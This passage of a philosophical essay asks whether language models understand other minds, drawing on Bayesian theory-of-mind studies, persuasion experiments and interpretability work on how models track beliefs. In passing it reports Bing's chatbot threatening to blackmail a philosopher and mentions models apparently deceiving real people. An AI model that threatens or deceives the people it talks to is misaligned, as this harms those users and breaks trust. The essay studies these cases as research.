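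Developers also train many models on the results of the models' own outputs. The model generates several replies to the same message, and training reinforces the ones that score well with raters or checking programs. Because the model's words are sampled partly at random, the replies work like the arms of a small experiment, and the scores measure the effect of each one. This is interventional data, though it covers little of mental life. A rater's approval is a mental effect of the reply, but usually nobody follows the advice during training, so the scores don't reflect later effects such as a quarrel with a friend.

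Tiehen's second step is therefore roughly true of the OLMo 2 base model, which had no training of this kind, and less true of GPT-5. Even for OLMo 2, it leaves out the many interventions that people have described in writing. The argument is a reason to expect weak causal understanding in models, but we need experiments to find out how weak it is.

### What a causal model of mind looks like

Researchers have built causal models of mind by hand, as Pearl recommends. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), a player in a maze wants one of four gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and the keys may be in closed boxes. An observer watches the player move and judges sentences such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1."

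The model predicts a player's action from her belief and her goal, on the assumption that she usually takes what she believes is the shortest route to that goal. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(−βc), where c is the number of steps in the shortest plan that begins with that action, and a higher β means she picks short plans more reliably. Suppose that β is 1 and she needs a blue key. If she believes it is in box 1, her plan takes 5 steps if she stops there and 8 if she walks past, so she walks past with a probability of about 0.05. If she believes the key is in box 2 and the step counts are reversed, that probability is about 0.95.

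The same model that predicts what the player does can also explain it, by inferring her belief from her action. If the two beliefs seemed equally likely at first and she walks past box 1, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.95 that she believes the key is in box 2.

Ying and colleagues had 100 people rate such sentences, and the model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.92. The correlation was only 0.19 for a comparison model that left out the player's behaviour and used only how often each sentence would be true across the possible mazes. This supports the view that people relate beliefs to goals and actions much as a causal theory would. Simulation theorists, who deny that people need such a theory, could also explain the match, since an observer who planned a route from the player's position would give similar ratings.

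In this experiment the player always knew where the keys were. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to players who can be uncertain or mistaken. The extended model's judgments correlated highly with people's, but those of GPT-4o and Gemini Pro, both now old models, did not.

### Fruit and films

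If a language model had a causal model of mind, its predictions should carry over to new situations and agree with its explanations. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested both in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. In their first task, a character called Jason stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason has beliefs about what is in each, and he likes apples, oranges or both. Nine combinations of beliefs, three of desires and nine of actual contents make 243 configurations. For each configuration, the researchers asked GPT-4o which container Jason would open and recorded the probabilities it gave to "box" and "basket".

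They compared these answers with several sets of rules. One set included Jason's beliefs, his desires and the effort of walking, while the others left out at least one of these. GPT-4o agreed best with the full set. The full set predicts "box" 85% of the time, so a model could often agree with it just by always answering "box". But GPT-4o agreed less with a rule that always predicts "box" than with the full set, so it was doing more than naming the nearest container.

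The second task replaces the fruit with films. The character is at a foreign festival where he doesn't speak the language. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each may be an action film, a romance or both. The early film corresponds to the box and the late one to the basket, so every configuration has a counterpart in the first task. GPT-4o again agreed best with the full set of rules, but less closely. The correlations between its answers to the two tasks were mostly low:

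| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two tasks |
|---|---|
| What the character will do | 0.48 |
| What he believes | 0.78 |
| What he wants | 0.18 |
| What he believes and wants, together | 0.39 |

Muchovej and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4o has no abstract model of minds. But the two tasks aren't quite equivalent. If Jason likes apples and hates oranges, a box with both is fine, because he can take an apple. Someone who likes action films and hates romances can't watch just the action half of an action romance, so he may sensibly wait for the later film. Waiting 85 minutes is also a bigger sacrifice than walking 50 steps. A person with a good theory of mind might therefore answer the two tasks somewhat differently, and the researchers report no human answers for comparison. But these differences between the tasks probably don't explain a correlation as low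 as 0.18 for desires.

Their third study avoids this problem by comparing GPT-4o's answers with each other within the same task. If GPT-4o predicts that Jason will walk to the basket only when he thinks the box holds nothing he likes, then it should infer that he had this belief when told that he walked there. The researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate which beliefs and desires GPT-4o's predictions implied, and compared these with the ones it gave when asked directly. A more lenient test required only that the mental state GPT-4o inferred would lead it to predict the action it was explaining. GPT-4o fell short on both tests in both tasks.

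This is the most damaging of their results, because it doesn't depend on how people would answer. A causal model should be internally consistent even if it is wrong about people. But Muchovej and colleagues overstate the result when they call the predictions and inferences "unrelated", because the two can fall short of near-perfect agreement and still be fairly closely related. People might also fall short if they had to make hundreds of these predictions and inferences.

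Muchovej and colleagues tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and took its answers directly from its next-token probabilities, so it could not reason in writing first. They expect other language models to perform similarly but tested no others. Their results are therefore good evidence that GPT-4o lacked a unified causal model of mind in 2024, but much weaker evidence about models that reason before answering.

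### Using a theory of mind on real people

Tiehen also proposes testing models outside the laboratory. People use their theory of mind in nearly all their interactions, so a model that had one should use it widely too. It should plead, threaten, bargain and lie when this would serve its goals. A model without arms has few chances to show that it understands how blocks fall, but it has many chances to show a theory of mind because it talks to people all the time. Tiehen finds little sign of such behaviour. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail and ruin him, but it did not act on the threat and had no clear aim in making it.

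Some evidence now suggests the opposite. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had language models and people try to change the views of about 4,000 participants in typed conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary volunteers, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The models shifted opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the debaters and 6.9 for the canvassers.

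In another of their experiments, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and a conversation with a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. These effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. The models' effect on opinions had fallen to about 2 points, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

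Researchers have also reported cases where models appeared to deceive real people. Tiehen accepts that regularly lying to achieve a goal would be far better evidence of theory of mind than any test score.

The persuasion results only partly meet his demand. The researchers told the models what to argue for and how, so the models weren't persuading anyone for purposes of their own. Persuasion may also be a learned pattern that works on most people, in which case a model could do it well without any idea of what a particular listener believes or wants.

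Several of Hackenburg and colleagues' findings fit this explanation. The average number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders, and accurate claims didn't work noticeably better than inaccurate ones. The models made about 37 claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the debaters' speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than elite debaters who had received extra coaching, though matching those debaters is still impressive. But if listeners respond mainly to the number of claims, neither the models nor the debaters need to know much about them to persuade them.

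*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "causal" theory of mind, which treats mental states as causes of behaviour, from an "associative" kind, which only links cues to likely behaviour. In the paper's game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose policy A from a set of three, such as proposals for regulating AI. The target knows only some of the policies' effects and at first prefers policy C. If it learned everything, it would choose B. It will choose A only if it learns two particular facts and doesn't learn certain others, so the persuader can't succeed simply by saying more.

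In one version, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the other, these are hidden and the persuader has to ask. The first target was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and always chose the policy that best fitted its values. Later targets were people, who either played an assigned role or judged by their own values. The researchers compared human persuaders with OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025. The figures show how often each succeeded:

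| Target | o3, states hidden | People, states hidden | o3, states shown | People, states shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| Person playing a role | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Random disclosure would persuade the program at most 7.5% of the time, so o3 was no better than chance when it had to find out what the program knew and wanted. People asked the program more questions than o3 did and told it less. o3 persuaded human targets at least as well as people did, although it asked them very little when their mental states were hidden. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 persuades by association and that persuasive success is no evidence of a causal theory of mind. They concede that trouble planning several steps ahead or handling an unhelpful conversation partner could also explain o3's failure with the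 program. Some of the comparisons with human targets used few games, with only 18 in one condition.

When o3 could see the target's values and knowledge, it chose the right facts about three times as often as people did. To do this, it had to work out how new information would change the target's preference, which looks like part of a causal understanding. Moore and colleagues suggest that matching the target's values to the available facts would be enough. That may be true, but it would mean that the human persuaders had trouble with this matching.

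The results from human persuaders also weaken Tiehen's proposed test. Many of them persuaded the program, so they evidently could reason about what a target knew and wanted. But they rarely reasoned this way with role-playing people whose mental states were hidden. Moore and colleagues calculated that what these persuaders said would have persuaded the program in only 2% of games, though it persuaded 34% of the people. People who have a theory of mind apparently don't use it this way when something easier works. A model's failure to use one in ordinary conversation is therefore weak evidence that it lacks one.

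GPT-5 beat people on the planning tasks in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, where rhetoric is less useful. The player can't argue with anyone and has to move objects and send characters in and out of rooms so that, for example, Liam ends up believing Ava is in the break room when she isn't. This requires choosing interventions for their effects on beliefs, which is close to what Tiehen says models can't do. GPT-5 was also about as good at producing beliefs as at answering questions about them, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much worse at producing them.

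But GPT-5's success depended more on the setting than people's did, even though a hospital and a wedding reception called for the same plans. An abstract causal model shouldn't be sensitive to the setting. The tasks also cover only how seeing leads to believing, which is a small part of such a model. The characters want nothing and do only what the player tells them, so GPT-5 never had to infer a desire from someone's behaviour or ask a question to find out what somebody knew.

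## Whether a model's internal states are about other people's beliefs

GPT-5 could move Liam and Ava between rooms so that Liam ended up with a false belief, but we can't tell from its moves whether anything inside it was about that belief. Tiehen thinks that nothing inside a language model could be about a belief. Outside researchers can't check this in GPT-5, because OpenAI keeps the model's parameters private. But they can inspect the internal states of open-weight models as the models process a story, and alter those states to see how the answer is affected.

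### What would make a state about Anna's belief

Suppose a model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality it is red", and one of its internal states seems to be about Anna's belief. At a minimum, that state should depend on what she believes, so it should change if the story has her believe the cup is green, but not if only the cup's real colour changes. The model should also use the state, so altering it should change what the model writes about Anna.

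The state must also be able to misrepresent what Anna believes, which is easy to confuse with Anna being wrong about the cup. If she wrongly believes the cup is blue, a state that stands for "Anna believes it is blue" is right about her. The state would be wrong about her if the story then said she had watched someone paint the cup red, but the model failed to update the state. The same sort of state should also appear in stories about a cancelled meeting or a hidden key. If it worked only for the colours of cups, we would suspect that the model had learned a trick specific to cups.

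The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed standards for deciding when an internal state counts as the model's own belief. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) lists these standards as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, the state should mostly match the facts, fit logically with other such states, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the model does.

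Uniformity and use apply equally to states about Anna's beliefs. Accuracy has to change, because the state should match what she thinks about the cup, not what is true of it. Coherence is harder to apply, because people's beliefs are sometimes inconsistent. If Anna thinks that everything in the cupboard is red, that the cup is in the cupboard and that the cup is blue, an accurate record of her beliefs will contain a contradiction.

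### Representing beliefs and having them

A model could represent a person's belief without having any beliefs itself. A detective's notebook, for example, can record that the butler thinks the safe is empty, but the notebook has no beliefs. Conversely, a toddler can believe there are biscuits in the tin before she has any idea that people have beliefs.

The two questions aren't completely independent, though. The notebook entry is about the butler only because the detective and other readers understand it that way. If a model's internal state were about Anna because of how the model itself used it, that state would be more like a belief than the notebook entry is.

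Most of the experiments test only whether models represent other people's beliefs. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the states they found meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standards.

### Probes and activation interventions

The network behind these models, a transformer, processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of several thousand numbers for every token, and these numbers are its activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from them. If h is the list of numbers and we want to know whether Anna believes the cup is blue, a typical probe calculates

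p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where w gives each number a weight, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that she does. The researchers adjust w and b on some stories and then test the probe on others.

In 2024, Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang read characters' beliefs from activations in this way, and changed the model's answers by manipulating those activations. That year, Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues found information about the real situation in the earliest layers and information about the protagonist's belief in later ones.

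A successful probe shows only that a model's internal states contain the information, not that the model uses it. A probe can also detect something other than what its designers intended. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained to tell true sentences from false ones did badly when the sentences contained "not".

Even with more elaborate ways of reading activations, the results can be hard to interpret. In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) took activations from a model that had processed a dialogue, put them into a second copy of the model, and asked the copy what the speakers believed, wanted and intended. They used Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For negotiations over food, water and firewood, the answers about beliefs were right at most 28% of the time, whichever layer the activations came from. For dialogues where one person tries to persuade another, the best figure was about 81%.

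Early layers gave the best results, and Li and colleagues conclude that models encode mental states mainly there. But early activations still contain most of the information in the original words, so the second copy may have recovered the dialogue from them and inferred the mental states itself.

An activation intervention tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers run the model on two stories that differ in some respect, copy activations from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes as their hypothesis predicts. They often copy only part of the activation. If h comes from the original story and g from the donor story, the new activation is

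h + RRᵀ(g − h),

where the columns of R are a few perpendicular directions of length one. Along these directions the activation now matches the donor's, and otherwise it stays the same.

Researchers can have a computer search for the directions that best produce the predicted change. But the search may find something the model doesn't normally rely on, or almost any replacement might have worked. In one experiment in *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), replacing a single random direction produced the predicted answer 58% of the time. Replacing one direction found by the search raised this to 88%, and replacing four raised it to 100%. Because random directions can succeed this often, search results should be judged by how much they improve on them.

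### A story about beer and coffee

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a model answers a question about a belief. It mainly studies Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In a story like the ones it uses, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model is then asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

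According to Prakash and colleagues, the model arrives at "coffee" like this:

1. It gives each character, object and drink a marker for its order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the bottle is the first object and the cup the second, and beer is the first drink and coffee the second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the markers for Carla and the cup together with the marker for "second drink".
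3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their markers to the last token before the answer. It then looks back for the place where the same two markers occur together, and retrieves "second drink".
4. It looks back again, this time for the word that goes with "second drink", and retrieves "coffee".

To test the last two steps, they used a donor story with the order reversed and different drinks. Carla fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle. The question is the same, so the right answer is now "tea", the first drink. They copied the activation at the last token from the donor story into the original story.

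When they copied the activation at a layer after the 56th, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, presumably because it had already retrieved the word by then. When they copied it at a layer between the 34th and the 52nd, the model answered "beer", which is the wrong answer to both stories. Beer doesn't occur in the donor story, but it is the first drink in the original. It is hard to explain this answer unless the activation at these layers contains only the marker "first drink", which the model then looks up in whatever story it is given.

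If the text adds that Bob can observe Carla, the model must also infer that Bob knows about the coffee. Without that sentence, the right answer to what Bob believes about the cup is "unknown". Prakash and colleagues report that the model creates a further marker for who can see whom, and uses it to retrieve information about Carla when the question is about Bob.

The experiments used only stories the model answered correctly. That makes sense for studying how the model succeeds, but it doesn't show what causes its mistakes about Carla's belief. The markers might be wrong, or a later step might use correct markers incorrectly.

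### Where models separate belief from reality

Nobody in the restaurant has a false belief. Steele and colleagues studied a harder case, in which Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red. They asked models with 7 to 14 billion parameters from three families (Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2) to complete "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is".

They found what they call a value slot, a small set of directions that holds the colour. When they replaced the slot's contents with those from a story with another colour, the model gave that colour instead. But the slot didn't distinguish the colour Anna believed in from the real one. Directions that the search had chosen for changing answers about Anna's belief also changed answers about the real colour, 87% to 95% as strongly.

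In one of the Qwen models, a probe on the activation at the colour word correctly identified every time whether the word came from the clause about Anna or the clause about reality. The activation contained this information, but the slot didn't depend on it, so a probe alone would have given a different impression of how the slot worked.

The model's activations distinguished belief from reality at the end of the question, where a separate set of directions, the router, selects which colour the model reports. Steele and colleagues showed this by copying the router's activation from a story about someone's belief, with a different object and colour, into a question that the model would normally answer with the real colour. The model then gave the colour that the character in the question's story believed the object to be, and never the colour in the story that supplied the activation. This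 happened in every test with all three families, and a matching router for reality had the opposite effect.

Removing the belief router was just as effective, reducing OLMo 2's accuracy on questions about belief from 96% to zero. Removing random directions made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the model normally relies on the router.

Steele and colleagues also compared beliefs stated in the text with beliefs the model had to infer. In one story, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben, so Carol should think it is blue. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, the answer changed in about 99% of cases. The slots for inferred and stated beliefs largely overlapped. In the base models, directions found with one kind of belief controlled the other kind 74% to 97% as well as they controlled their own. The researchers got similar results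 for the value slot when they replaced the colours with materials.

These models have internal states that vary with what a story character such as Anna believes, and they use those states to answer questions about her. When researchers copy the wrong colour into one of these states, the model reports the wrong belief, which at least shows that the state's contents can fail to match her belief. But the test stories come from a few short templates, and almost all are about colours.

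The experiments also establish only that the model uses these states to report a belief. In their companion paper, Steele and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones go to Ben. They found directions that completely controlled which colour the model reported. Changing these directions did not affect who the model said should get the object, which a different set controlled. The separation was weaker in another model, Falcon3, where changing the reported colour also changed the recipient about half the time.

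That experiment was about colours, but the same could be true of beliefs. Li and colleagues give an example in which a model correctly infers that its negotiating partner wants firewood, but then offers water. When explicitly prompted to consider mental states, it made a sensible offer. An internal state that controls what a model says about someone's mind may therefore have little influence on what the model does next.

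### Stated beliefs and inferred beliefs during training

Some components of language models are specialised for keeping stated beliefs apart from facts. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports an investigation by a system of AI agents on a topic set by people. The agents studied prompts that say James believes something false, then ask either what James believes or what is true. They looked for the attention heads (components that move information from one token to another) that keep the belief and the fact apart.

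In Pythia-1B, a small model from 2023, switching off a single attention head cut accuracy on what James believes from 86% to 34%, but the model still answered questions about the facts correctly 71% of the time. Switching off three other heads cut accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on James's belief to 100%. The heads apparently have opposing effects, with the first pushing answers towards whatever James is said to believe and the other three pushing them towards what the model learned in training. Neither change did much damage to the model's general ability to predict text.

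The attention head for James's belief became important early in training. Pythia-1B was already good at reporting stated beliefs after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, whereas its ability to stick to the facts developed gradually.

Inferring an unstated belief is evidently much harder. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* tested Pythia models on the stories about Sean and his book, in which the reader has to work out what Sean thinks from whether he was in the room. Pythia models of every size stayed at chance throughout training. The larger OLMo 2 models, which were trained on at least ten times as much text, did better, but only late in training.

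Pythia's head is poor evidence of a state about anyone's belief, because when the prompt has just stated what James believes, a model only needs to copy the right word. The late improvement in OLMo 2 is also hard to interpret. At some points, accuracy on certain false-belief passages jumped just as accuracy on certain true-belief passages dropped. The model may have been becoming more likely to name the original location rather than better at tracking what Sean saw.

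### Whether the mechanism only matches words with names

Much of the restaurant mechanism would work without any notion of belief. The story links "Carla", "cup" and "coffee", so a system that recorded which words go with which name would answer correctly. The lookup also doesn't seem specific to minds. Qin Dai and colleagues had earlier found order markers that help a model keep track of attributes, such as the cup being blue and the bowl being green. A model could presumably use the same markers to answer a question that isn't about Carla's mind, such as "What did Carla put in the cup?"

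Even the answer "unknown" need not involve the idea of ignorance. If the question is about Bob and the cup, no drink in the story has both Bob's marker and the cup's, and the model's instructions are to answer "unknown" when a character is unaware of something. The model could get the answer by looking for a drink with both markers and answering "unknown" when there is none.

The router is harder to explain this way. Its donor story was about a different object in a different colour, so the activation can't have contained a link between "cup" and "blue". It must have contained something more general, such as "give the value according to the person, not the real one". A defender of the name-matching view could say that this just means "use the clause that mentions the person".

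Carol's case is harder to explain that way, because no clause links Carol with a colour. The model has to go from Carol to Anna, whom she saw, and from Anna to the colour Anna used. This can still be described as matching words, with "sees" as an extra link. But Steele and colleagues also told GPT-4o mini that a character believed something was one colour, then described it being repainted. The model updated the belief in 91% of cases where the character could see the repainting, and kept the original belief in 84% of cases where the character could not. This experiment tested only the model's answers, not its activations.

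The name-matching view can account for all of this only if it includes links that depend on who saw what, and when. With enough such links, it starts to resemble a simple theory of how seeing leads to believing. It would still lack much of what we mean by belief. Beliefs lead people to act in certain ways given what they want, and Steele and colleagues never asked what a character would do.

OLMo 2 13B fits neither description very well. In the stories about the book, Anna moves it herself, so she always knows where it is. But when asked where Anna would look, the model leaned more towards the old location if Sean had been out of the room. Sean's ignorance shouldn't affect the answer about Anna if the model keeps a separate record of what each character believes, or if it has simply linked each name with the right place.

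### Old photographs and misleading signs

Photographs, maps and signposts don't have minds, but like beliefs, they can differ from reality. If someone photographs a blue cup and then paints the cup red, the cup is still blue in the photograph. A map may show a bridge that has since collapsed, and a signpost may point the wrong way because a lorry hit it. If a model treats these things exactly as it treats Anna, its mechanism isn't specifically about beliefs.

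Psychologists have compared how children understand beliefs with how they understand photographs. In a test devised by Deborah Zaitchik, a child sees someone photograph an object, the object moves, and the child says where it is in the photograph. Autistic children often pass this test but fail false-belief tasks, which led some psychologists to think that people have a special mechanism for understanding minds. Josef Perner and Susan Leekam objected that the photograph isn't false, since it correctly shows how things were when it was taken. A signpost that points the wrong way is a better match for a false belief, because both misrepresent the present.

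Steele and colleagues' companion paper comes closest to running this test on the internals of language models. They compared beliefs with paintings, films, dreams, the past, reported speech and hypothetical situations. A cup had one colour in reality and another in the belief, painting or other context. They searched for directions that controlled the answer in one context and applied them unchanged to the others. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is the effect in the original context, the transferred directions averaged 0.73 for a Qwen model, 0.89 for Pythia and 0.71 for Falcon3. Belief didn't stand out from the other contexts, although paintings did slightly, because directions found with them transferred less well.

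These models therefore seem to have a general way of tracking what is true in a particular context, such as according to Anna, in a film or yesterday. However, the models in this experiment had only about 3 billion parameters. In their paper on belief, Steele and colleagues found that a Qwen model of that size couldn't reliably keep a belief and reality apart when a story contained both.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, borrowed a method from brain research that compares responses to stories about false beliefs with responses to stories about pictures containing false information. They had GPT-5 write 100 new stories of each kind, then picked out the units in other models that responded more strongly when a question required thinking about minds. They included some control stories that simply described people, to avoid picking units that respond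 to any mention of a person. They report causal evidence that such units matter for theory of mind, but call their overall evidence for shared "social world models" suggestive.

The two results are compatible, because a model could use the same router for Anna and a painting and also have units that respond more to stories about minds. People may be similar, since understanding that a belief can be false plausibly involves understanding that a representation can be false.

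So a model that uses the same mechanism for beliefs and pictures could still have a notion of belief, but only if it also understands how the two differ. If Anna watches someone repaint the cup, her belief changes, but an old photograph of the cup stays the same. The experiments with Carol test whether a model updates the belief it attributes to a person when she sees a change. Replacing Carol with a photograph would test whether the same model knows that photographs don't update.

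### How well the states survive rewording

If a state is about Anna's belief, it shouldn't matter much whether the text says that she "believes", "reckons" or "is convinced" that the cup is blue. Steele and colleagues located the belief router using text with the word "believes", then tested it with the other two expressions in a single Qwen model. It still worked, and the donor's colour appeared in at most 1.4% of answers.

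Broader changes of wording reduced the probes' accuracy more. The companion paper used four versions of the sentence that introduces each context. Probes identified the colour in the painting, dream or belief correctly 89% to 95% of the time when the wording was fixed and 69% to 84% of the time when it varied, which is still far above the 25% expected from guessing. Bortoletto and colleagues likewise found that representations of belief were structured but sensitive to changes in the prompt, and that editing the activations could correct the resulting errors.

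Some sensitivity to wording is expected, because changing the words changes the activations even when the meaning stays the same. People may also find one description of a scene easier to follow than another. The effect of "thinks" on OLMo 2 is a more serious problem, because the verb changed which belief the model attributed to the character. If a state depends more on the verb than on what the character saw, it is only loosely about her belief.

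### Dennett's alternative

Daniel Dennett argued that we can predict many systems by treating them as rational agents with beliefs and desires, which he called taking the intentional stance. In his view, if this works reliably, the system has those beliefs, and there is no further fact about whether it really has them. Whether a system has beliefs therefore doesn't depend on finding a special inner state.

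Daniel Dennett gives the example of a chess program whose designer remarked that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark helped predict the program's play, although the program contained no explicit rule to that effect. On Dennett's account, a language model could likewise have a view about what someone believes even if researchers never found an internal state that represented that person's belief.

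van Dijk and colleagues apply similar ideas to language models. Instead of asking whether a model has "real" understanding, they ask in what circumstances it would be reasonable for people to attribute understanding to it.

Dennett's view still limits when we can say that a model has beliefs about what other people think. If we treat OLMo 2 13B as having beliefs about what Sean and Anna think, we would expect its answers to depend on what each of them saw, and we would often be wrong, especially after the word "thinks". The same assumption predicts GPT-5's answers much better. On Dennett's view, the answer therefore varies by model and by topic, and the evidence can come from models whose activations only the developer can inspect.

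Realists reply that having a mental state must involve more than successful prediction. Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up the right one. We could predict its replies by treating it as an intelligent person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a jukebox because it lacks the right kind of process between question and answer.

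Dennett could answer that Block's machine could not exist, because the number of possible conversations is astronomically large. Any system we could build would need a more efficient organisation to behave so well. That is a good reply to the worry that we might meet such a machine, but it doesn't answer Block's point about what thinking is. The reply also makes a system's internal organisation relevant, because it explains why the predictions succeed.

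The experiment with beer and tea shows that a realist can gain predictions by looking inside the model. Prakash and colleagues predicted "beer" from their hypothesis about the markers. Nobody would have predicted it by treating the model as having a view about Carla's belief. Dennett could accept this, because he agreed that one can also predict a system from its design. The result shows that the markers exist and work as hypothesized, but it doesn't show that they are about Carla's belief.

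A realist could get closer to an answer by adding an action to Anna's story. Suppose she wants to drink from a blue cup, and the text says she believes the cup on the table is blue. Researchers could replace "blue" with "red" in the model's slot for her belief, leaving her wish and the real cup unchanged. If the model then predicted that she would walk past the cup and look for another, the state would have much of the effect we expect from a state about her belief. If the model answered that she thinks the cup is red but still predicted that she would pick it up, the state would look more like a label for answering one kind of question.

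## Whether a correct attribution amounts to knowledge

Suppose a model passed a test like this in the friend's case. It would then have an internal state that correctly represents her as disappointed. But a lucky guess can also be true and about the right person, and hardly anyone thinks that counts as knowledge.

Researchers disagree about whether language models know anything. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, put the question to 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists. Of the philosophers, 54% said that the models of the time had no knowledge and 11% said that they had some. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 34% saying yes and 31% saying no. The sample is small, and 11% of the philosophers is only about six people. Both positions still have defenders. Cappelen and Dever, quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful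 (but Problematic) Language* (2026), hold that ChatGPT is as much a cognitive agent as a human being and can know and believe things, a view they call the "Whole Hog Thesis". Goddu and colleagues, as summarised in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), argue that models don't know anything in the human sense.

Part of the disagreement is about what knowledge requires. On the traditional analysis, someone knows something if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Analysis of Knowledge*, most epistemologists think all three conditions are necessary, but few still think they are enough.

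### Truth and belief

The statement is true because the friend is disappointed, and it would be true even if she never told anyone. Suzgun and colleagues also found that models from 2024 had a weak grasp of the fact that people can only know what is true. That is a gap in the models' concept of knowledge, but it doesn't prevent them from knowing things. A three-year-old can know where her shoes are without having thought about what knowing involves.

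The belief condition is harder to assess. Epistemologists usually have outright belief in mind, which is closer to being sure of something than to thinking it likely. The philosopher Colin Radford doubted that knowledge requires it. In his example, Albert thinks he is guessing on a history quiz but correctly says that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. He also gets most of the other questions right, so he evidently remembers some history he learned. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. Others reply that he has a tacit belief, or that he doesn't know.

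GPT-4 was in a similar position with the question about Lisa's curtains, which it answered correctly once it only had to say what was more likely. If Radford is right, a model's failure to commit to an answer doesn't show that it lacks knowledge.

Researchers can also treat belief as a degree of confidence and check whether that confidence responds properly to evidence. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), models were confident and accurate when given true evidence, but reacted inconsistently to conflicting evidence and became less confident when given irrelevant evidence. For example, a model might become less sure that the friend is let down after reading what she had for lunch.

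Fierro and colleagues also consider a much stricter standard, under which a model believes something only if it believes everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it. Llama-3-8B said that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't lay eggs, so by this standard it didn't know that platypuses are mammals. But plenty of people would say all three things if asked quickly, and nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs, so this standard would leave people with very little knowledge too.

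Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang raise a more basic objection, arguing from considerations about rationality that models don't think at all. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reply that this argument fails, but they suspect that if models do think, their thinking is purely associative and neither rational nor irrational. If they are right, a model might move from "curt message" to "let down" much as a person moves from "salt" to "pepper". Whether the resulting state is a belief depends on whether beliefs must respond to reasons, and many philosophers think they must.

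### Reasons

The justification condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. If someone is sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails, she doesn't know that it will, even if it does. Internalists think that a person's justification depends only on what is in her own mind, such as her evidence.

The user has given the model some evidence, the loose plan for Sunday and the curt message. But it's possible to have good evidence for a belief and hold the belief for some other reason. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Ingrid ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous and decides that it is because a black cat crosses the street. Similarly, a model might write "she feels let down" about almost any curt message and then mention Sunday because an explanation sounds better with a cause. To test this, the user could delete the plan from the prompt and see whether the model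 still writes that she feels let down.

Fierro and colleagues propose a weaker test. They asked Llama-3-8B to explain step by step why platypuses are mammals, checked that the steps were correct, and concluded that the model was justified. The correct steps show that the model can produce a good argument, as Ingrid could have done by listing the crime statistics if asked, but the model's original answer may have had another source.

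### Reliability and a rule that ignores Sally

Externalists don't require a knower to be able to give reasons for her belief. Reliabilists require instead that the belief come from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Fred Dretske liked this approach because it allows a frog or his dog to know things. It also seems to be the easiest way to argue that models have knowledge, since we can measure how often they are right.

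But a high score can be misleading. In stories like Sally's, a system could simply answer with the place where the owner left the object. This rule is right exactly when the owner missed the move, so its score is the share of stories in which she missed it. The table compares the rule with a system that tries to track what the owner saw and gets 80% of stories right both when she missed the move and when she saw it.

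| Test of 100 stories | Owner missed the move | Owner saw the move | Score of the rule | Score of the tracking system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50 | 50 | 50% | 80% |
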